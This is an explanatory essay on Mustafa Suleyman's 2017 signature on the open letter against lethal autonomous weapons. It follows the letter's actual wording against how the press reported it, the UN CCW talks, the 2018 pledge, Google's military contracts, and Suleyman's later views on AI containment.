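# Mustafa Suleyman and the 2017 Open Letter Against Autonomous Weapons

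## The August 2017 letter: what it asked for and who signed it

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks people without a human making or authorising that decision. Newspapers and campaigners usually call such weapons killer robots. One example is a drone that searches an area with its own camera, picks out a person and fires. A drone that a pilot steers from a distant base does not qualify, however advanced it is, because the pilot decides whom to attack.

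In August 2017 Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the London AI company DeepMind in 2010, signed an open letter about autonomous weapons to the states that belong to a United Nations weapons treaty. Elon Musk and more than a hundred other founders of AI and robotics companies also signed it. Suleyman had stayed at DeepMind when Google bought it in 2014. He moved to a post at Google itself at the end of 2019 and left in January 2022. He co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI that year, and since March 2024 he has led Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's consumer assistant and its own models. The letter he signed was rather more limited than that week's headlines suggested, which matters because Microsoft sells technology to armed forces.

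States have never agreed on an exact definition of these weapons. The one above follows the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018). Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017) instead describes weapons that, once activated, select and fire on targets without further human intervention. Unlike the Forum's definition, this one includes weapons that target things other than people, such as a drone that hunts tanks or fuel depots by itself.

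### The treaty and the meeting that never took place

The treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, which opened for signature in 1981. It is a framework whose rules are in separate protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) lists five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after a war. Campaigners like to cite the laser protocol because states adopted it in 1995, before any army had acquired or used the weapon. Member states decide by consensus, which in practice gives each a veto.

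From 2014 to 2016, the states discussed autonomous weapons informally for a week each year. In December 2016 they agreed to set up a Group of Governmental Experts, a body of states' delegates, to discuss them formally. *Talks to Explore 'Killer Robots' Ban* (Abramson, 2017) reports that Russia had said it was too early for this but did not block the decision. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on the next annual meeting, the group was to hold ten days of talks in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, with a first session in April or August and a second in November. The states wanted a report from the group and did not ask it to draft a treaty.

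The August session was cancelled for lack of funds. Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to chair the treaty's annual meeting, announced the cancellation on 30 May 2017. In *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed several states that had not paid their dues, and Brazil above all. Brazil had last paid its CCW contribution in 2010 and owed 86 percent of the arrears across four disarmament treaties. Schmitt (2017) noted in *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks* that the cancellation cut the year's talks by half. When the founders released their letter on 21 August, the day the experts had been due to meet, diplomats had known about the cancellation for nearly three months.

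### What the signers asked for

The letter has six paragraphs and fewer than 300 words. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosts an early copy, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, with the same text as the Future of Life Institute's page of the same title (2017).

In the first paragraph, the signers describe themselves "as companies" whose technologies others may repurpose for autonomous weapons, and say they therefore feel especially responsible for raising the alarm. The phrase is slightly odd, since individual founders signed the letter, with their job titles. It is hard to tell from the letter whether DeepMind, which Google owned, was taking a position as a company. This mattered little at the time, because the text doesn't commit anyone to anything.

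In the second paragraph, the signers welcome the new expert group and make their only offer, technical advice from their researchers and engineers.

In the third paragraph, after complimenting Ambassador Gill, the founders ask the states to "work hard at finding means" to prevent an arms race in these weapons, protect civilians from their misuse, and avoid their destabilising effects. A ban would be one means of preventing an arms race, but so would limits on numbers or types. Asking for protection from *misuse* also allows, at least grammatically, that some use might be acceptable.

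In the fourth paragraph they regret the cancelled session and urge the states to double their efforts in November.

Newspapers quoted the fifth paragraph, in which the founders write that lethal autonomous weapons "threaten to become the third revolution in warfare." An earlier open letter, from 2015, had named gunpowder and nuclear arms as the first two. The founders expect armed conflict on a greater scale than ever and at speeds that people cannot follow. They fear that despots and terrorists will use the weapons against innocent populations, and that hackers will make them behave in undesirable ways. They also compare the weapons to a Pandora's box that will be hard to close once opened. This comparison is the best evidence for reading the letter as a call for a ban, since it suggests that the weapons should not be developed at all.

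The signers end the letter by imploring the states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

The 2017 letter does not define the weapons or use the words "ban", "prohibit" or "treaty". It leaves all action to governments, and its signers do not promise to avoid building the weapons, selling them or doing research that would help others build them. That promise came only in a separate 2018 pledge, whose signers agreed to "neither participate in nor support" such weapons.

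### Where the ban came from

The call for a ban appears in the press release issued by the University of New South Wales in Sydney. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, republished it as *Killer robots* (2017). According to the release's first sentence, the founders were urging the UN to address the weapons and "ban their use internationally". Toby Walsh, the professor of AI at the university who organised the letter, said in the release that he strongly supported a UN ban like those on chemical and other weapons. Ryan Gariepy of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics called outright for a ban. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed as a company founder, wanted a treaty banning the weapons. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wanted the international community to handle autonomous weapons as it had handled biological,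 chemical and nuclear arms.

Some of the signers clearly did want a ban, and reporters who wrote that about them were right. The mistake was to attribute the demand to everyone on the list. Morris (2017), in the Fortune article *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, called the letter itself "more circumspect" than the release, but the article's headline does not reflect that difference. The Guardian's headline, preserved on a James Madison University page as *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017), was just as strong. RNZ, the New Zealand broadcaster, used the headline *Experts call for UN to ban killer robots* (2017), but wrote in the text below it that the experts wanted the UN "to take action". Even the Future of Life Institute's own news item, by Conn (2017), was titled *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for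 Ban*.

Not everyone did this. The German broadcaster DW used the accurate headline *Tech leaders warn UN of killer robots threat* (2017). Human Rights Watch described the letter as a call for "diplomatic action", though its staff were campaigning for a ban and might have welcomed the founders' support for one. It did add that the action was meant to prevent the weapons' development and use, which the founders had not quite said.

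### Who signed, and in what order

Walsh organised the letter and announced it at an AI conference in Melbourne. Gariepy of Clearpath, until then the only company to have formally called for a ban, was the first to sign. Readers of those headlines would also have thought that Musk led the effort, with Suleyman close behind; Morris wrote of "Musk and Suleyman's group". The mistake most likely came from the press release, which lists Musk and Suleyman first and second in a short selection of notable names. The letter's own list is arranged by country and starts with Tiberio Caetano of the Australian firm Ambiata, so Musk appears far down, among the Americans.

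The early copy of the list includes Suleyman twice, once together with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and once alone, as "founder & Head of Applied AI". The press release names Suleyman but not Hassabis, although Hassabis was better known and Conn, writing for the institute on the same day, names both. This suggests that Suleyman signed first, by himself, and that Hassabis joined shortly before publication, too late to be included in the release or for anyone to delete Suleyman's separate entry. The later list is consistent with this, since it has a single joint entry, alphabetized under Suleyman rather than Hassabis.

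This is an inference, and a clerical error could produce the same evidence. Shahid Memon of the Indian firm Vanora Robotics also appears twice on the early list, once alone and once with a colleague, and nobody has corrected that duplicate since. If the inference is right, Suleyman did not merely follow his chief executive in signing, but this does not show how strongly he felt.

The number of signers also varies by source. The press release gives 116 founders from 26 countries, and most newspapers took their figure from it. Conn gives "nearly 100 companies". The Future of Life Institute's page now shows 110 signatures, but some of these entries name several founders of one company, so they cover 137 people. The early list has 100 entries covering 125 people, which roughly matches Conn's figure but not the press release's. Neither list gives 116 however it is counted, so the drop from 116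 to 110 does not mean that six people withdrew. The page invites more companies to write to Walsh, and some names were added later, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Suleyman seems to have made no statement in 2017 about why he signed the letter, which others had organised. The university's press office quoted Walsh and three of the signers, but not Suleyman, and neither Conn nor Morris quotes him. Bengio said that autonomous weapons offended his sense of ethics and would hurt the good uses of AI. Suleyman may have thought the same.

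### Could anyone verify a ban?

The main objection to a ban in 2017 was practical. IEEE Spectrum, the engineers' magazine, set it out in *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*: civilian industry has many good uses for autonomy, commercial and military technology are barely separate, and a weapon with a human in the loop can differ very little from one without. ("Human in the loop" means that a person must approve an action before the machine carries it out.)

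If an armed drone finds a target, shows it to an operator and waits for the operator to press a button, a software change that removes the wait turns it into an autonomous weapon. The airframe, camera and warhead stay the same, so an inspector can't tell by counting drones whether they are autonomous, and the owner could restore the button during the visit. Autonomous weapons are therefore harder to inspect for than nerve gas, because an inspector can at least find a stockpile of the gas.

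Gariepy more or less conceded the point. Speaking for himself and not for the other signers, he told the magazine that he knew of no feature that both turns a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one and is easy for an outsider to audit. He proposed auditable fail-safes that would trace who had authorised a machine to fire on its own, rather than prevent it from doing so. He admitted that this raised further questions, such as whether an authorisation covers the release of one weapon or the pursuit of a target for a set length of time. He also hoped that the UN talks would spread the understanding that no one should fight a war with autonomous weapons, which might restrain governments even without a ban. These suggestions are sensible, but they don't provide a way to verify a ban, and the fail-safes assume that autonomous attacks will occur.

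Walsh told the magazine that an international ban was likely the best way to limit the technology's role on the battlefield, and pointed to the bans on chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. He did not say how anyone would check compliance. The convention on biological weapons has never had inspectors, and most states regard it as a success, but the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after joining it. Walsh's examples show that states will adopt bans they cannot verify, and perhaps that such bans attach a stigma to a weapon, but they are less reassuring to a government that expects its enemy to cheat. The roboticist Mary-Anne Williams, who had signed the 2015 letter, told the magazine that a ban might stop countries such as Australia from building defensive robots and leave them exposed to countries that ignored it.

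These objections apply more to the press release than to the letter. Someone who thought a ban was unworkable could have signed a request to "find means" in good conscience, so Suleyman's signature does not show whether he thought a ban could work.

### What became of the request

The expert group met in November 2017. Digital Watch reported in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting* that the group had concluded that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them. The member states then gave the group ten more days to meet in 2018. Years of further talks produced no binding rules, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting to negotiate them.

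The treaty's members took that up in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries proposed negotiations on new rules, including Brazil, whose arrears had been a major reason the August 2017 meeting was cancelled. Most states favoured a binding agreement, but the meeting agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument over the next two years. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning on the last night, the draft still had the states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the conference president, Julien Thoni, gave AFP much the same account of the change of verb, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*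 (The New Indian Express, 2026).

The experts are to report in 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the result will be binding, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The United States had asked for five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while campaigners called it watered down. Both descriptions are fair, since the states had agreed in 2017 only to discuss the weapons and have now agreed to write something about them. But the founders had warned nine years earlier that there was not long to act.

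Activists told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in a few places, though not widely. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, gives the most specific case, linking to reporting by the New York Times. On 6 July 2026, a group of Russian drones flew at the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with no operator in control. The developers had trained the software to find fuel canisters, and it had found some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside three people who were running for shelter, killing them all. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, while acknowledging that the civilians were not the target. The drones would count as lethal autonomous weapons under Human Rights Watch's definition, but not under the World Economic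 Forum's, because they were targeting fuel rather than people.

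## What Suleyman promised at DeepMind: the sale terms and the 2018 pledge

In the 2017 letter, the founders asked governments to act but promised nothing about their own work. Two such promises were made during Suleyman's years at DeepMind. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it accepted limits on what it could do with the lab's technology. In July 2018, Suleyman himself pledged to have no part in lethal autonomous weapons. Google has since abandoned its promise, but Suleyman's formally still stands.

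### The condition of the 2014 sale

According to Demis Hassabis, as quoted in the AI publication Transformer, the acquisition agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind" would serve "military or intelligence purposes". TIME reported in August 2024 that Google had promised never to use the technology for military or surveillance purposes, while Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, wrote of "military or weapons purposes". The wording matters because using DeepMind's software to schedule repairs to an army's lorries would serve a military purpose but hardly a weapons purpose.

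Only the contract could settle this, and neither company appears to have published it. The evidence for the condition is therefore testimony, mostly from DeepMind's side, but it is fairly good. Hassabis negotiated the sale, and when Perrigo said in a question to him in 2025 that he had signed such a contract, Hassabis answered without disputing it.

Suleyman's role in winning the condition is uncertain. TIME credits the lab's leaders as a group, while Perrigo credits Hassabis alone. As a co-founder, Suleyman presumably supported it, but calling it his achievement would go beyond what these accounts support.

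The founders also wanted a say over what Google did with their most powerful work. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 report for the magazine 1843, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. A person familiar with the sale told Hodson that the agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build, meaning a system able to do every kind of mental work that people do. Another source said that all three founders, including Suleyman, sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. Suleyman, who led DeepMind's health work, also set up an independent panel to review that work, which suggests that he believed in outside oversight.

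Hodson's source thought the board gave DeepMind solid legal backing. If so, DeepMind made little use of it. TIME reports that the board met only once and that Google soon replaced it with a general ethics policy. DeepMind's leaders tried and failed to win more autonomy in 2021, after Suleyman had moved to Google. In 2023 Google merged the lab with its other AI team, Google Brain. A more active board might not have helped with weapons anyway. As Hodson describes it, the board's authority was over AGI, which did not exist, and armies can make use of much less capable software.

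### Project Maven and Google's 2018 principles

Google's staff forced the company to take a public position on weapons in 2018. Google was then working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage and help choose targets. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract and several resigned, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google's leaders at first refused to give in, as Nolan (2026) recounts in Fortune, but then decided not to renew the contract.

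The sale condition did not clearly forbid Google's work on Maven. As Hassabis worded it, the condition covered technology that came out of DeepMind. Google had plenty of its own AI researchers, so it could work on Maven without breaking its promise as long as it didn't use DeepMind's technology. An unnamed DeepMind employee told TIME in 2024 that the lab "may have been unhappy to work on military AI" in the past, but this vague recollection doesn't establish what Suleyman thought of Maven or whether he tried to stop it.

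On 7 June 2018, Google published a set of AI principles. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that day that the company would not pursue projects "likely to cause overall harm", including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. The weapons limit covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people, and the surveillance limit covered those that violated internationally accepted norms.

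Kelleher's headline was a bit harsh, since a missile guidance system plainly fails the weapons test. But the test gives no clear answer for Maven, the project that had caused the trouble. The software's immediate purpose is to label vehicles in drone footage. An analyst may then use the labels to plan an air strike or to keep a convoy away from a minefield, and Google could argue over whether the labelling "directly" facilitates injury. TIME also noted that the principles did not rule out military customers and allowed Google to build technology with some risk of harm if it judged that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

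Still, the principles had some effect. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist and now one of Google's sharper critics on this subject, credits them for Google's decision later in 2018 to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract. Their main weakness was that Google had written them alone and could change them without anyone else's consent.

### The July 2018 pledge

The pledge is the only one of these commitments that carries Suleyman's name. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that had publicised the 2017 letter, announced it on 18 July 2018 at a large AI conference in Stockholm. *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) lists the initial signatories as 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations. The web page for the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute, 2018) showed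 5,218 signatures by April 2026.

Suleyman signed the pledge, though not all reports from that week name him. Conn's press release mentions Hassabis and the company but not Suleyman, Fortune (2018) refers to DeepMind's co-founders without listing them, and Defense One (2018) names Hassabis, Shane Legg and Suleyman. The first three individuals on the Future of Life Institute's published signatory list are Hassabis, Legg and "Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind, Co-Founder", and the first organisation is Google DeepMind. Neither Google nor Microsoft is listed as an organisation, but Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, signed as an individual.

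The signers declare that no one should let a machine decide whether to take a human life. They call for laws against lethal autonomous weapons and, since such laws do not exist, promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons.

Participating in something means doing part of the work. An engineer who writes the software that a drone uses to select its targets participates in its development, and a company that assembles the drones participates in their manufacture. Trade covers buying and selling, so a signer who brokers weapons built by others also breaks the promise. Use mostly concerns soldiers, although a contractor who keeps the system running during an attack would probably be participating too. Some cases will be borderline, but most people would agree on most of them.

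"Support" is much harder to define. The signers must have meant it to cover something that participation does not, or they would have had no reason to add it. Investing in a firm that makes the weapons would surely count, as would lobbying for an army to buy them. Selling an army computer chips, cloud storage or a general-purpose language model is a less clear case. A company that does this helps, in a sense, with everything the army does, and so do the engineers who improve the product. If all of that counts as support, hardly anyone at a large AI company could keep the promise while the company has a major army as a customer, but if none of it does, a signer could keep the promise while supplying most of the components of an autonomous weapon, as long as they didn't ask what the components were for.

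The pledge does not define "support". Whether help counts as support probably depends on how specific it is and how much the supplier knows about the customer's plans. Selling office software to a defence ministry does not support lethal autonomous weapons, but adapting a vision model for a customer that has said it wants a drone to attack people on its own surely does. Most contracts that AI companies now sign with armed forces fall somewhere between these two cases.

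The pledge is also narrow in what it counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. According to Conn's press release, the term excludes drones under human control and systems that merely defend against other weapons. The pledge therefore doesn't cover an AI system that recommends people to kill if an officer approves each strike, even after only a few seconds of review. It also didn't cover Maven, which aided human analysts. Suleyman could have kept to the pledge's exact terms while doing military work that every reported wording of the sale condition would have forbidden.

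The pledge has, though, lasted better than the other commitments in one way. Suleyman signed with his DeepMind title, but nothing in the text limits the promise to his time there or sets an expiry date. The signers presented it as a substitute for missing laws, so one could argue that it would lapse once governments passed some. They have not, as the Geneva meeting of November 2026 made clear. The pledge also has no penalty or procedure for checking compliance, so it depends entirely on whether the signers care about keeping their word.

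### What Google did after Suleyman left

Suleyman left Google in January 2022 and had no part in what followed, but those events show how far such commitments can be relied on when a company comes under pressure.

By 2024, according to TIME, Google was bundling DeepMind's technology into cloud services that it sold to governments and armed forces, including those of Israel and the United States. That May, nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the staff, signed a letter asking the lab's leaders to cut off military users and set up a body to keep them out in future. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told a staff meeting in June that the lab would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google's terms of service legally bound its cloud customers. But several Google workers had told TIME that the company has little insight into what government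 customers do with its systems. If so, Google would struggle to tell whether an army was breaking the terms. Google said its contract with Israel was not directed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the limits on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. Perrigo wrote two months later that the promise from the 2014 sale was "no more". Nobody seems to have announced its end, and it may have lapsed gradually as Google absorbed the lab.

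On 27 April 2026, Google signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI models on classified work for "any lawful governmental purpose", according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Under this standard, usually called "any lawful use", the supplier adds no limits beyond those in the law. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted it, and Anthropic had refused. States have never agreed on binding rules against lethal autonomous weapons, so an army can lawfully use one if it obeys the ordinary laws of war.

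According to Common Dreams, which relies on reporting by The Information, the agreement gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making" and requires it to adjust its AI safety settings when the government asks. The agreement also contains wording against autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance without human oversight and control, but Turner objects that the wording covers only what the Pentagon "should not" do and is not binding.

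A staff protest in 2018 had made Google give up a contract, but a similar one failed this time. More than 600 Google employees, many of them from DeepMind, sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified work. A week after the deal, Nolan (2026) reported that DeepMind's British workers were trying to form what would be the first union at a leading AI lab.

So Google broke or withdrew both promises it had made as a company. It is harder to say whether Google has broken the pledge that DeepMind signed, because nobody has shown that Google's models have controlled a weapon that selects and kills people on its own. Turner also acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, so the company still refuses some weapons work. But it has given up the right to refuse particular uses of its models once the Pentagon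 has them.

### Explain, renounce or resign

Turner spent the months before the deal trying to stop it. He sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal that included contract terms and a review body. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment. Turner resigned after Google signed and published an essay about the people who had promised in 2018 not to support autonomous weapons and were still working at Google, including Hassabis, Legg and Dean.

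Turner argues that the Pentagon wants to use AI in lethal autonomous weapons, and he notes that in 2026 it requested more money for autonomous weapons than for the Marine Corps. Google is trying to build the best AI in the world and supply it to the Pentagon, and it has signed away its power to restrict how the Pentagon uses that AI. In Turner's view, a signer who keeps improving Google's models under those conditions looks very much like they are supporting the weapons' development. That signer has three honest options: explain in public how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it and why, or quit. Turner rejects silence because governments and companies would learn from it that safety-minded people will not act even when someone crosses their clearest line.

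Turner considers the objection that failing to prohibit a use is different from supporting it. A company that sells steel without asking what the buyer will make with it isn't supporting every weapon made from that steel. The objection has some merit. It is also unclear how much a large language model would help a drone choose its victims, since a drone that has lost its radio link can't reach a model in a data centre. Turner answers that a blindfold does not absolve anyone of responsibility, meaning that Google chose terms that would keep it from finding out how its technology was used.

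Turner's argument is the stronger one, though by less than he thinks. The steel merchant's defence works when the buyer's plans are unknown and the product is the same for everyone. Google knows that this buyer wants autonomous weapons, and if the reported terms are right, it has agreed to change its safety settings on request, which goes further than declining to forbid something. A model could also help engineers write a weapon's software without running on the weapon itself. But this shows only that Google may come to support such weapons. Whether it already does depends on what the Pentagon is using the models for, which outsiders don't know and Google may not know either. Despite this uncertainty, it is still reasonable to demand that signers explain themselves, because explaining takes little effort and a promise to the public gives the public some claim to an explanation. The demand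 that they resign if they have no explanation is harder to defend.

Hassabis gave Perrigo something like an explanation a year before the Pentagon deal, but he did not mention the pledge. Asked whether he had compromised, he said he didn't think so. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win, so DeepMind needed to work with governments. He also said that freely downloadable models had spread the technology so widely that withholding it would achieve less. He wanted DeepMind's specialised work to be in areas such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought it had a moral duty to help. "Nothing's changed about our principles," he said, because the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm.

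That last claim is at best half true. Google's 2018 principles did include such a test, but they also listed weapons and surveillance that Google would not build, and Google deleted that list. Turner adds that a rule to decide each case on its merits is not a principle, since a principle is meant to bind people before they are tempted. Hassabis has a stronger case that democracies need good AI for their defence and that a leading lab should help them. But as Turner says, that doesn't mean the lab must accept whatever terms a government demands. It could offer missile defence but refuse to let its models choose human targets. Hassabis's own examples, cyber defence and biosecurity, don't require autonomous killing either, so they give no reason to drop the pledge.

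Hassabis seems to trust having a say in decisions more than he trusts a governance board. Turner quotes him as doubting that such a board would act well "when it came to the crunch", but thinks he adopted this view only after Pichai had refused to let DeepMind have a board with real independence. The earlier Ethics Board met only once, which somewhat supports Hassabis's view. But he had a say in April 2026, and Google still signed terms that Turner considers weaker than OpenAI's.

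Turner did not discuss Suleyman because he was writing about people who had stayed at Google. But his argument would apply just as well to a signer who had moved to another company with similar contracts.

Dean's case comes closest to testing it. In March 2026 he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and more than 100 employees urged him to oppose any deal that crossed basic limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. He was still at Google when Turner's essay came out, but had left by early August. Turner then added a note saying Dean had honoured his pledge, while conceding that no public information linked his departure to the Pentagon deal. The praise seems premature, because although Dean no longer works for a company that had accepted those terms, he has given no public reason for leaving.

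## What Suleyman has said about weapons since, at Inflection and at Microsoft

Suleyman has talked about the dangers of AI much more publicly since he left Google in January 2022. As head of Inflection, he named autonomous weapons as one of those dangers, usually in a sentence or two. At Microsoft, he has concentrated on AI systems that might escape human control. His two fullest statements there, an essay and a long interview from late 2025, don't mention autonomous weapons.

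### Containment and The Coming Wave

Suleyman's main work from the Inflection years is *The Coming Wave* (September 2023), a book written with Bhaskar about AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. They argue that almost every important technology gets cheaper and spreads, and that nobody knows how to keep control of AI and synthetic biology. They call such control containment, and define it as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and possibly even close down a technology.

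In a book excerpt, *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), Suleyman compares containment to guardrails that keep "humanity in the driver's seat", a looser idea than sealing a technology off completely. The guardrails are built from technical, social and legal mechanisms, including regulation, which he thinks is essential but not enough. He also wanted governments to license powerful AI systems, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023).

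The excerpt lists questions for judging how hard a technology will be to contain, and by most of them an autonomous drone would be hard to contain. Its software is easy to copy, its parts are getting cheaper, and it is designed to operate without human oversight. Suleyman's example of a technology that lets a weak side do great damage is a drone swarm facing a conventional military. He also asks how much strategic advantage a technology brings. Chemical weapons bring little and have many drawbacks, he writes, so states can give them up more easily than a lead in AI. This poses a problem for Toby Walsh's 2017 case for a ban, which relied partly on the chemical weapons precedent, although Suleyman was comparing chemical weapons with AI in general, not with autonomous weapons.

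In the opening chapter, Suleyman and Bhaskar list "automated wars that could devastate countries" among the worst things the new technologies might bring, alongside AI-driven cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. They think each is unlikely but so harmful that it needs urgent attention. According to a summary by the blog survival8 (2026), the tenth chapter describes the killing of the Iranian scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh with a remote-controlled, AI-assisted gun, which Suleyman and Bhaskar treat as a preview of what is coming. They predict that as drones get cheaper, more groups will be able to kill from a distance, victims will find it harder to tell who attacked them, and states will be less able to deter attacks or protect their citizens.

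The Fakhrizadeh case is an odd choice if the worry is machines that decide whom to kill, because a gun that someone fires by remote control isn't a lethal autonomous weapon. It better illustrates the book's main subject, cheap technology giving small groups powers that only states used to have. Suleyman made the same argument in interviews. Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, summarise his view that small groups with such powers were the main near-term threat, while AI pursuing its own aims was perhaps a decade away.

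### Would he ban them?

Suleyman and Bhaskar are sceptical of bans, at least on whole technologies. They doubt that states or companies would unilaterally give up something of such military and commercial value. They also think a ban on developing new technologies would be dangerous, because societies that stop innovating tend to become unstable and collapse.

Neither argument is a strong objection to a treaty on autonomous weapons. A society could do without drones that choose their own victims and still have all the medicine and clean energy promised in the book. The argument about incentives is more serious, since armies clearly want these weapons, but the purpose of a treaty is to ensure that no state has to give them up alone. Someone could accept the whole chapter and still support a ban on this one use of AI.

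In their review of Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* for a US military journal, Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) list the kinds of containment he recommends: regulation, better technical safety, new forms of governance and ownership, and new ways to hold people accountable. Their list doesn't include a ban on autonomous weapons, though a short review would leave a lot out. They mainly criticize him for relying too much on nation-states, when containment would require states to give up some of their power in order to cooperate.

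In the opening chapter, Suleyman also recalls warning a room of technology executives, a few years after founding DeepMind, that AI might destroy privacy, put large numbers of people out of work and produce a "lethal suite of new cyberweapons". His last slide was a still from The Simpsons of townspeople with clubs and torches, and the executives were unmoved. He doesn't mention the 2017 letter or the 2018 pledge there, though either would have fitted.

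In the extract that Rowe (2025) published in *FROM THE PAGE*, Suleyman writes that the people who built the first nuclear weapons had no more power to prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford had to prevent car crashes. This suggests he might think that inventors' promises to stay away from weapons can't achieve much without governments, because inventors lose control of their inventions so completely. The 2017 letter, which asked governments to act, fits this view better than the pledge does.

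### A different arms race

In August 2023 Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer published an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, *The AI power paradox* (2023). They describe online misinformation as the short-term threat, say that "autonomous warfare seems plausible in the medium term", and treat AI that improves itself beyond human control as further off and more speculative. They also point out that nearly all AI has both civilian and military uses, since a system that can drive a car can drive a tank.

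Bremmer and Suleyman propose three international bodies or regimes. A scientific panel would establish the facts, as the UN's climate panel does. A board modelled on the one that monitors the financial system would respond to crises and could order dangerous models taken offline. The third, most relevant here, would manage the rivalry between the United States and China. They suggest applying the monitoring and verification methods of arms control to advanced chips and data centres.

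This partly avoids the verification problem that Ryan Gariepy conceded in 2017, since inspectors can count chips and find data centres. But such inspections would not find autonomous weapons, because a drone can run its targeting software on a small processor. The two authors concede a similar point, that controls on chips can do little about a model once someone has trained it.

In 2017 the founders asked states to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman want to prevent a race in AI as a whole, including weapons. They also think rules made by governments alone will fail, because private companies control the technology. They want AI companies to attend the summits and sign the agreements, while states keep the final say. They do not mention the 2017 letter, the CCW or a weapons ban in the essay.

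Suleyman did bring up the UN talks a few weeks later, in late September, at a public discussion transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Power Paradox*. Asked whether AI needed new kinds of regulation, he said that existing law covered a lot, but that nobody had defined autonomy for software. For lethal autonomous weapons, he said, people had been trying to define it "for almost twenty years at the U.N." The treaty's members had taken up the subject only in 2014, nine years earlier. He mentioned the talks to illustrate how hard autonomy is to define, and did not say what states should do about the weapons.

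He said much more about chips. In October 2022, the Biden administration had restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China. Suleyman thought this first round of controls had missed its aim, because Nvidia had designed a compliant chip, the H800, that could still train models somewhat more advanced than the best then available. But he expected the controls to constrain China severely in the longer run, since it would need at least five years to build an alternative. He called them "a declaration of economic war" and told the audience to expect retaliation. He also saw them as leverage to get China to negotiate, and thought the two countries might agree, for instance, that AI models should not make it easier to manufacture weapons.

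In December 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman wrote for the International Monetary Fund that AI policy should help to attain geopolitical advantage without "sleepwalking the world into a new arms race". These aims are hard to reconcile, because a country that pursues an advantage in AI gives its rivals a reason to race, as Suleyman had just explained in the case of the chips.

### What Inflection promised

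Inflection was one of seven AI developers that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Suleyman said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the commitments included stress tests, sharing good safety practices, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. He called the commitments an important first step, but said that Inflection was already doing some of these things and that companies were only reporting on themselves. In the Foreign Affairs essay, he and Bremmer wrote that such pledges were no substitute for binding law.

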